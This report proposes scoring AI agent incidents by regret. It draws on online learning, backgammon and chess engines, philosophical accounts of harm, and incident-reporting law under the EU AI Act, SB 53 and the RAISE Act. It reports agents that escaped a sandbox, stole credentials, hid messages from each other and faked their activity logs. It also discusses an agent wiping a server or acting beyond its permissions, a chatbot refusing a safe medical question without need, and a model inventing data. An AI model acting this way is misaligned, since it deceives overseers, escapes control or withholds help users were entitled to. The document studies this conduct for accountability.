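**Online learning** is the study of programs that make predictions one after another and learn from each result. Here regret means the program's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Orabona's first example is a guessing game. In each round, the player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals another, and the player's loss is the square of the difference. The best single guess in hindsight is the average of the opponent's numbers. A player who always guesses the average so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, or about 32 after 1,000, even if the opponent is trying to make the player lose.

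This guarantee needs no assumptions about where the numbers come from, so it is useful for designing algorithms. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) applies the measure to language models and also describes a stricter version that compares each choice with the best one for that round. Both versions use losses that the player learns only afterwards, and both keep the sequence of loss functions the same when they swap in a different choice. In an incident, however, a different first action often changes what follows. For example, the warning no longer matters if a backup is in place.

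"Counterfactual regret" would be a good name for this report's measure, but game theorists already use the term for something else. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced it as a way to compute strategies for poker. At each point where a player must act without seeing the opponent's cards, the algorithm compares the available actions with the player's current strategy and multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player tried to get there. Reducing these regrets one by one improves the whole strategy. After the algorithm had played 2 billion rounds against itself in a simplified poker with about 1.6 trillion states, a perfect opponent in that game could win only about two thousandths of a small bet per hand from its strategy.

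For the reckless database agent, counterfactual regret is 3 for continuing, because the warning appears only 10% of the time. It is 4 for skipping the backup, because this version is calculated as if the agent keeps its current strategy afterwards. Weighting regret by how often a situation arises is sensible for improving a strategy, since common situations matter more than rare ones. It makes less sense for an incident that has already happened, because the agent did get the warning, and the rarity of warnings doesn't make ignoring it more excusable.

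### Backgammon and chess

Backgammon players use regret to rate each other. A backgammon program estimates the "equity" of a position, which is the average result from there. After each roll, it compares the equity of the best move with that of the move the player chose. In an example from Zare's *A Measure of Luck* (2000), a player with an equity of 0.3 rolls well, so that the best move would bring it to 0.5, but chooses a worse move and reaches only 0.4. The player had 0.2 of good luck and made an error of 0.1.

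In a companion article, Zare (2000) extends this to a whole game, where a player's final score minus the starting equity is the sum of the player's luck and skill relative to the opponent. This is the identity derived above, except that it counts gains instead of losses and subtracts one player's errors from the other's.

The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB) awards titles to players with a low rate of these errors, as calculated by the program eXtreme Gammon from recorded tournament matches. According to the US Backgammon Federation's *Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB)* page, a Master needs a rating of 6.5 or lower and a Grand Master 4 or lower. In principle, a player could become a Grand Master while losing every match. BMAB also requires individual applicants to declare their tournaments in advance and submit every declared match, so they can't submit only the matches they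 played well.

Backgammon programs calculate a player's error rate in different ways. GNU Backgammon divides total error by the number of non-trivial decisions, according to the *Overall rating* page of its manual, while its rival Snowie divides by all the moves of both players. In about 300 matches, GNU Backgammon's rates were 1.4 times higher on average. Any such average can mislead. In another of Zare's examples, a player can either make one error of 0.03, after which the next three moves are forced, or play correctly now and make three errors of 0.02 later. The first option has twice the error rate per unforced move but half the total error. A severity score should use the total, because an AI agent that takes thousands of harmless steps and one reckless one would have an excellent average.

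Chess programs score each move against the best one available, measuring the loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In a game from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black captured on b2 with the queen, and the program rated White 1.14 pawns ahead. The move it rated best for Black would have left White 0.95 pawns ahead, so the capture lost Black 19 centipawns.

According to *Game Intelligence* (2023), this measure's main weakness is its unit, the centipawn, which is worth more in some positions than in others. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) explains that losing 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position but hardly matters in an overwhelmingly won one. The chess site Lichess therefore converts centipawns into winning chances. *LLM CHESS* (2025) grades language models' moves by the site's thresholds, under which a loss of 10 percentage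 points is an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder. Measuring an AI incident by the number of files an agent opened would have the same weakness as counting centipawns, because opening a list of passwords can matter far more than opening a lunch menu.

Lichess also warns that Stockfish, the chess program it uses, can't measure how hard the best move was to find. Regret has the same limitation. An agent that overlooks an obscure safeguard gets the same score as one that ignores a plain warning, if their actions fall equally far short of the best available ones.

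### Why games need an engine

Regret is practical in these games because a program can compute it. The program has the complete rules, so it can list every legal move, work out the exact odds of each dice roll, and play out a position thousands of times to see how it tends to end. The players also agree on what a win is worth. An AI incident may come with a good record of what the agent did, but it has none of these advantages. Nobody can list everything an agent could have done with an internet connection, or run the Hugging Face breach ten thousand times to see how often it ends badly.

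Even an engine usually has to estimate the value of a chess position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that neither people nor engines can calculate the exact value of most positions. The study used positions with only a few pieces left, for which complete databases of perfect play exist.

An engine's estimates also favour players who play as it does. Zare used Snowie to score a match between a weaker setting of Snowie and another program, Jellyfish. The error totals showed Snowie's side playing slightly better, by 0.8 percentage points of winning chances. Jellyfish had won the match, however, and when Zare instead subtracted its good luck from the final result, it was still ahead by 6.8 points.

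Zare thought that adding up the errors had probably come closer to the truth in this match, because the luck estimate was noisy. More matches would reduce that noise but not the engine's bias. GNU Backgammon's manual gives a more extreme example of such bias. When the program, on its weakest setting, analyses a match between that setting and a stronger one, it rates the weaker player as the favourite.

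The same thing could easily happen with AI incidents. If a scorer used one company's language model to identify the best available action, the scores would probably favour agents that behave like that model, including the company's own.

Subtracting luck from the result avoids this bias if the estimated luck averages zero. In backgammon, the known odds of the dice guarantee that. *AIVAT* (2016) extended the approach to games with hidden information such as poker, where it cut the number of hands needed for a reliable comparison by a factor of ten. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among AIVAT's main uses. AIVAT also relies on knowing the rules of the game and the strategy of at least some players. For a real incident, the odds are estimates, and a scorer who gets them wrong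 will confuse luck with regret.

A long record can at least reveal such mistakes. GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* jokingly labels anyone with improbably good dice a "Cheater". If a developer's agents kept taking what looked like terrible risks without anything going wrong, the scorer would probably have overestimated the risks or missed a safeguard.

### Regret scores for AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that scores AI incidents by regret. The closest precedent is a test of AI agents in *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026). The test scores each step by the difference between the best achievable chance of success and the chance that remains after the agent's action, then adds up the differences over the episode. This is the regret formula with chances of success in place of losses.

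The test consists of 60 short stories about time travel. In one, a troupe can perform its dance only if a golden dragon head is on the van and the dancers go to the right gate. The agent may read some records and then go back in time to load the head itself, but it can't change anything it has read. There is a 70% chance that the head was left behind in the hall, and an agent that sees it there in a photo can no longer load it. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%, a regret of 70 points. In the other 30% of cases, the photo shows that the head has already gone, and the dance can still go ahead. Counting only successes would not reveal the mistake in those cases, but the regret is 70 points whatever the photo shows.

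Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of episodes with such a trap, and DeepSeek Flash did so in 4%. For Sonnet and two other models, at least 97% of the regret came from reading records rather than from their choices after travelling back, which a success rate alone could not have shown so precisely.

The results also illustrate an odd property of regret, which is that an action adds nothing to the score when the agent has no better option left. After reading a record that ruled out a change it needed, Sonnet tried to make the change anyway in 39% of cases. These attempts add nothing to its score because they all came when no plan could still succeed. Likewise, an agent that keeps deleting files after it has destroyed everything of value gets no extra regret.

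Zhang could calculate exact scores because the stories are small enough for a program to work through every possibility. Even so, checking the stories took seven rounds, in which language models solved each one from its text and listed objections. In the last round, the models still found gaps in 8 of the 60 stories, but none changed the answer. There is no such program for a real incident, and gaps in its description may well change the answer.

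Existing severity scales for agents avoid this difficulty by grading what an action does. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action on three properties: whether the environment offers a way to undo it, whether its effect reaches beyond files and other objects that belong to the user, and whether it gives someone lasting access or new powers. The top level is for a series of completed actions that get steadily worse, such as copying data out and then deleting it. A program can apply these rules to a record of the agent's actions without estimating any probabilities.

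None of the three properties depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose one agent permanently wipes an infected server because nothing else would stop the infection from spreading, and another wipes a healthy server of the same kind by mistake. Both get the same grade, although the first decision has no regret and the second may have a great deal.

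## Which alternative the decision is compared with

An AI agent monitors an accounting firm's computers at night. At 2 a.m. it finds an infected server and permanently wipes it, destroying files that will cost $40,000 to recreate. To score this decision, the scorer must compare the wipe with an alternative, called the baseline action. So far the baseline has been the best available action, but there are at least four other candidates: doing nothing, following a default policy, doing what a competent human would have done, and doing what an earlier model would have done.

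If nobody acts, the infection has an 80% chance of spreading to the firm's other machines, which would cost $100,000. Disconnecting the server immediately costs $5,000 and stops the infection. The firm's policy is to phone the on-call engineer, who would also disconnect the server, but there is a 20% chance that the infection would already have spread. A competent technician would spend ten minutes checking before disconnecting it, and there is a 5% chance that this would be too late. The agent's previous version would have restarted the server, which stops this infection one time in four.

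| Baseline | Alternative action | Expected loss ($1,000s) | Score of the wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available action | Disconnect at once | 5 | 35 |
| Competent human | Check, then disconnect | 10 | 30 |
| Default policy | Phone the engineer | 25 | 15 |
| Earlier model | Restart the server | 60 | −20 |
| Doing nothing | Leave it running | 80 | −40 |

The wipe is a costly mistake under the first three baselines, but it saves the firm money under the last two.

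An action's score against any baseline is its regret minus the regret of the baseline action. For example, the wipe has a regret of 35 and phoning the engineer has a regret of 20, so the wipe scores 35 − 20 = 15 against phoning. Changing the baseline therefore shifts every action's score at a decision point by the same amount, and can't change which action is worst.

The choice of alternative can change the order of two different incidents, though. Suppose another agent sends a confidential newsletter to the wrong mailing list, with an expected loss of 20, when it could have sent nothing and lost nothing. By regret, the wipe is worse, with a score of 35 to the newsletter's 20. If both are compared with doing nothing, the newsletter ranks as worse, because it still scores 20 and the wipe scores −40.

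### Doing nothing, step by step

Doing nothing, which looks like the most neutral baseline, can be defined in several ways. Researchers compared these definitions while trying to train agents to do a job without needless damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines in tiny simulated worlds, subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward whenever the world departed from the baseline.

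The first baseline was the state of the world at the start. In a simulated sushi restaurant, this baseline led some agents to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. The second baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since it would have broken without them.

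The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. At each step, it compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step, and takes the agent's earlier actions as given. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. A vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still whole, so comparing only the immediate results would miss the harm. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared two projected futures, one following the action and one following inaction. In both, the agent does nothing after that step.

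The same method would work for incidents, as long as the scorer includes every step. Suppose the accounting firm's agent had caused the infection by running a program that it knew was infected. Running the program scores 80 and the later wipe scores −40, for a total of 40. A scorer who looked only at the wipe would credit the agent for limiting harm that it had caused.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem with comparing a decision to doing nothing. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so there is no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if stopping halfway through moving a company's data would ruin everything, almost any blunder the agent makes looks good by comparison.

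### Policies, people and predecessors

A default policy avoids this problem by specifying a sensible action for each situation. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insurance that charges for each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. The charge is the risk of the action minus the risk of a "safe default" that serves the same purpose with less effect on the outside world. For example, the safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the safe default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed change.

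The insurance contract fixes these defaults in advance, so an operator can't see the charge and then choose a more favourable default. Anyone who scores incidents against a default should also fix it in advance. But the score can be misleading if the default is a poor choice. If the accounting firm's agent follows its default and phones the engineer, and the infection spreads in the meantime, the agent scores zero, even though disconnecting the server would have been much better.

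The human baseline suits a deployer who is deciding whether to use AI at all. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) separates the mistakes people would have made without AI from those they made because of it. When a clinician using an AI image reader misses a cancer, the AI caused the mistake only if the clinician would have found the cancer unaided. If an agent works alone, the scorer also has to imagine the human, including their skill and speed. This baseline also excuses an agent that performs only as well as a person when it could easily have done better.

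Comparing an agent with an earlier model helps show whether an update made things worse, and the developer may be able to run the old version on the same task. But it is a poor measure of severity because the score depends on how bad the old version was. The agent in the example gets 20 points of credit only because its predecessor would have restarted the server. If the next version wiped the server in the same way, it would score zero.

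### Harm compared with a default action

The choice of baseline is also a problem for philosophers who try to define harm. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula, but replaced "without it" with a default action that the user of the formula has to specify:

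harm = E[max(0, U* − U)]

U is how well off the person actually is, and U* is how well off they would have been under the default action. E is the average over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about the case, including how it turned out. The "max" keeps cases where the action helped from cancelling out cases where it hurt.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but they say that doctors systematically prefer the first. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

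If the treatments are the only options and a death counts the same whatever its cause, choosing either one has zero regret, so regret doesn't distinguish between them. A scorer who thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one has to include that difference in the losses. Richens and colleagues do this by subtracting an extra penalty for harm. In their model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, one dose had 98% of the maximum benefit and a tenth of the expected harm of the most beneficial dose.

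*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise measures the share of people who do worse under an action than under an alternative, even though the action is better on average. Using such shares to choose between more than two options can lead in a circle, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, showed with an invented example about tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
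|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth of patients die; the rest keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | Half are cured, with side effects; half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | One sixth are cured without side effects; the rest develop a less resistant form |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that kept switching to the option that harmed fewer people could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than if it had never treated them. Ranking options by regret can't produce such a cycle, because each option has a single expected loss and the scorer compares those numbers.

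### Harm compared with a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) also uses a default, but it is a level of well-being instead of an action. Under the paper's definition, an event harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left the person even worse off.

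They apply this to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The self-driving car would hit it in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to respond to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, whose injuries would have been much worse in a collision. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. But if the only alternative was to carry on, the harm wasn't strict, so the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

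In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend the definition to amounts of harm. The harm is how far the person's actual well-being falls below the default, or below the best alternative outcome if that is lower than the default. One of their examples is a customer with a $100 restaurant bill in a place where a 20% tip is normal. If the most she can tip is the $5 in cash she has with her, a $5 tip does the waiter no harm and a $1 tip does $4 of harm. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although a $20 tip is $10 less than the best she could do for the waiter.

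Richens and colleagues find that the first treatment harms 0% of patients and the second 10%, while Beckers and colleagues find 16% and 20%. The 16% are people who die after the first treatment but would have survived with the second. Richens and colleagues object that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient, which the doctor can't know in advance. This is a strong objection when scoring decisions, because such a comparison makes the same mistake as using hindsight regret.

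### Failing to help

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) lists five objections to the account. One of the two that matter most for scoring incidents is that the account confuses harming someone with failing to benefit them. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong.

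Regret has the same problem. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. They are, and the chatbot has reliable information about this, but it refuses to answer. If one in fifty such users stops taking a medicine and needs $1,000 of treatment as a result, the refusal has an expected loss of $20. Answering has almost no expected loss, so the regret is about $20. Ten thousand such refusals would have a total regret of $200,000, nearly six times that of wiping the server.

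One could accept this result. Users do lose out when a chatbot refuses unnecessarily, and a measure that ignored this would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. But most people wouldn't call every unneeded refusal an AI incident, and counting them all could make it harder to notice the break-ins and deletions that a severity score is supposed to highlight.

A better reply is to use a default action to divide regret into two parts. The first part is how much worse the agent's action was than the default, and the second is how much better the best available action was than the default. For the wiped server, the default is the firm's policy. The agent did 15 points worse than the policy and could have done 20 points better than it, which gives the regret of 35. Only the first part would count towards severity, and the scorer could report the second separately.

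This makes the choice of default very important. Beckers and colleagues point out that Robin might reasonably expect the clubs if he had been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season. Similarly, a general chatbot may have no duty to answer medical questions, in which case the refusal is only a missed benefit. But if a pharmacy runs the chatbot to answer these questions, the default is to answer, and the full $20 counts as harm.

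Klocksiem has suggested a different solution, distinguishing between there being harm and someone having done harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) raise three sets of problems for this approach in their reply, *Doing Harm*.

Default actions and default utilities can also give different answers. In another version of the story, Batman doesn't give Robin the golf clubs, and Robin is robbed by a thief who would have left him alone if he had been holding one. Richens and colleagues think Batman only failed to help, since he had no duty to give Robin the clubs. Beckers and colleagues think Batman harmed Robin, though not that he is to blame, because Robin ended up worse off than the default of not being robbed. The same question comes up when an AI refuses a request and the user ends up in hospital. For severity, the default action seems the better choice, because the score of a refusal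 then doesn't depend on what happened to the user afterwards.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The other objection concerns harm that something else would have caused anyway. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Under a "but-for" test, Alice harmed Bob only if he would still have the clubs had she not taken them. Eve would have stolen them anyway, so Alice's theft doesn't count as harm under this test.

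Beckers and colleagues reply that a good definition of causation already solves this, because it lets the analyst hold some of the actual facts fixed. Eve did not steal the clubs, and if that is held fixed, Bob would have kept them if Alice had not stolen them. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.

Neither method can be applied automatically. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. If the analyst ignores the effect on Eve, Alice did $1 of harm. If the analyst includes it, she did none. Richens and colleagues think the right choice depends on the question being asked, while Beckers and colleagues object that this choice gives the analyst too much freedom to get the result they want. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives that are relevant to the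 person's situation, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are relevant.

Regret avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on what the agent could have known. If an agent carelessly deletes a company's files an hour before an unsuspected virus would have destroyed them, the but-for harm is zero, but the regret is as large as if there had been no virus.

If the agent knows that the harm is coming, its regret can be zero even though it directly causes the harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone near two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell which camp is which, so it bombs one to try to protect the refugees, and hits the refugees' camp. By Beckers and colleagues' definition the drone harmed the refugees, but by a but-for test it did not, because they would have died anyway. If bombing a camp was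 the only chance of saving them, and only their survival counts, the drone's regret is zero. That seems right as an assessment of the decision, but it is a strange severity score for the bombing of a refugee camp.

Regret gives a clearly wrong answer when several agents cause the same harm and any one of them would have caused it alone. Suppose two agents are about to publish the same list of passwords, and each knows that it can't stop the other. Neither makes things worse by publishing, so each has a regret of zero. The solution is to score them together, against the alternative in which neither publishes. If one company runs both agents, this is also the fairest way to score the company.

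### What "available" means

People who agree to compare an action with the best one available can still disagree about which actions were available. The manufacturer had allowed the car only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. Bob claims that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle in time. Adding this option turns the harm into strict harm, assuming he is right about his driving. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but anyone scoring severity has to decide which options to count.

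A reasonable rule counts an option as available if the system knew of it, had permission to take it, and could carry it out, though each condition needs to be applied with some care.

The scorer can't determine what a system knew from its behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that behaviour doesn't reveal how much harm an AI system believed its decisions would do, because different internal models of the world can produce the same behaviour. So "knew of" has to mean something other people can check, such as whether the agent's instructions or tool list mentioned the option. As with the shop's agent, looking for a better option also counts as an available action.

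Permission matters because an agent shouldn't get a worse score for respecting its limits. If the accounting firm doesn't let its agent disconnect machines, the best permitted action is to phone the engineer, and wiping the server has a regret of 15 instead of 35. The firm's own score should count its decision to withhold that permission. Otherwise, a developer or deployer could improve an agent's score by taking good options away.

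This condition can give an agent credit for exceeding its authority. If the agent disconnects the server without permission, the expected loss is 5, compared with 25 for the best permitted action, so its regret is −20. To prevent this, the scorer has to count unauthorised action as a loss in its own right. Here, that loss would have to be more than 20 for the disobedience to count as an incident at all. Being able to rely on an agent's limits has no market price, but leaving it out of the score amounts to valuing it at zero.

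Whether the system could carry out an option depends on its tools, its skills and the time it had. A customer with only $5 can't leave a $20 tip, even if she wants to. Often the system could have attempted an option but might have failed. The scorer should then treat the attempt as available and include the chance of failure in the attempt's expected loss.

### Why a more capable agent can score worse

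More capable agents generally have more options, which can raise their regret for the same conduct. Suppose the firm's agent does have permission to disconnect machines, but an older agent at another firm doesn't know how. Both wipe an infected server and cause the same damage. The newer agent's regret is 35 because it could have disconnected the server, while the older agent's is 15 because its best option was to phone an engineer.

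This difference is defensible when judging a single decision. People expect more of a doctor at the scene of an accident than of a passer-by, and an agent that could have saved the files with one command made a worse choice than one that couldn't.

Regret is misleading for comparing agents. If the newer agent phones the engineer instead of wiping the server, its expected loss is 25 and its regret is 20. The older agent's wipe has an expected loss of 40 but a regret of only 15, so the newer agent gets a worse score for a safer action. Over several years, a developer's regret scores could rise even as its agents did less damage, because the best available action kept improving.

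Comparing each decision with a fixed default policy corrects this. If the default is to phone the engineer, the older agent's wipe scores 15 and the newer agent's call scores 0, which is the right order. A scorer who wants to compare models or follow a trend therefore needs to use the same default for all of them, and can still use the best available action to examine what went wrong in each incident.

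## What incident reports contain and how regret can be estimated from them

To estimate regret from an incident report, a scorer has to know what the agent did, what information it had and what else it could have done. Under most reporting rules, though, a company has to report an incident because of the damage it caused, and most of the required information is about that damage.

### What makes an incident reportable

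*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on how to define an AI incident as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. The laws that require companies to report incidents define them more narrowly.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". The definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) covers any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), separate articles of the Act apply this duty to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most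 capable models.

Developers of those models can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act. It asks for unusually full reports, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises as covering the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, so a company has to grade the incident before it has had much time to investigate. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

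Under the Code, a company should report patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, if it can reasonably connect them to a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A near miss doesn't need a report if no serious incident follows it.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable "frontier" models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

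- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
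- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last kind can occur without harm to anyone. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A regulator could learn from the report that something serious had happened, but not much about whether the company should have prevented it.

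New York copied California's four kinds of incident in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires the same four parts in each report, but companies will have only 72 hours to send it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

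The OECD has a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and the European Commission is trying to align the EU's rules with it. The OECD uses the word "incident" only for events that lead to harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

OpenAI's framework covers more than these laws. The company promised it after admitting that it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

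Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. Safety and alignment teams put the case on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI publishes cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. If the teams decide not to disclose a case, the employee who flagged it can take it to senior leadership.

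The framework favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain, and the first six cases include several in which the agents apparently hurt nobody. In one, a model invented earnings data after failing to find the real figures. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

| Scheme | Requires actual harm? | Covers near misses? | Asks what else could have been done? |
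|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, apart from some breaches of rights | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Only if connected to a serious incident | No, but asks for a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | No |
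| OECD framework | For an incident, but not for a hazard | Yes, as hazards | No |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Yes | No known requirement |

The root cause analysis in the Code of Practice comes closest to covering alternatives, because an explanation of why an agent did something often suggests what would have stopped it. But a company could write a good analysis without listing any option the agent rejected. When Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the Code in 2025, the EU had not yet described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

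### Why California didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

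The breach falls outside three of the law's four definitions. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. The agents stole credentials and got into a database, but they aren't known to have taken any model's weights. Nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion.

The fourth definition, deception of the developer, is harder to decide. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion may not apply, since it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR reported after the hearing that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could reasonably call that deception outside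 the exclusion, but would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have fallen under his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout the development of a model. New York's law uses the same definitions as SB 53, so a similar breach there in 2027 would probably not be reportable either, though the company would have to reach that conclusion faster.

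The officials may have applied the law correctly, and a legislature that wants reports only of deaths and billion-dollar losses can set the threshold there. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains that the law is also supposed to produce evidence about the risks of AI. That evidence is difficult to gather under a threshold that excludes the Hugging Face breach, and the report concludes that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

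### Proposals for reporting less harmful incidents

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research centre, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover most of the 2026 cases. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the brief notes that the EU doesn't require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

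The brief therefore also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, and follow-up checks that developers have fixed what went wrong. It suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that give companies some legal protection in return for reporting early and candidly. Its most important recommendation for estimating regret may be that rules should specify what data developers must preserve, because investigators can't work out what an agent knew when it acted if the company has deleted the logs.

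Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a more detailed way to decide which incidents deserve attention. Their framework has eight criteria for whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
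4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault affecting other systems or countries?

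An incident that meets the third criterion goes in the top category, "escalate", whether or not anyone was harmed. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people catch it. The Hugging Face breach would probably meet the criterion, because OpenAI lost control of its agents.

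Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. They escalated five, put two in a middle category called "alert", and discarded three. One of the alerts was for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords. The near-miss criterion triggered this alert because the realised harm rated 2 or 3 but could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

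The severity criterion worked less well. Users of the chatbot Grok created non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and Gomez and colleagues report that the case escalated once they assessed the images as a group. But they also report that the case never reached level 4 in any single category of harm, because the scale described harms such as loss of dignity poorly. It is hard to see how the case could then have passed a test that requires level 4.

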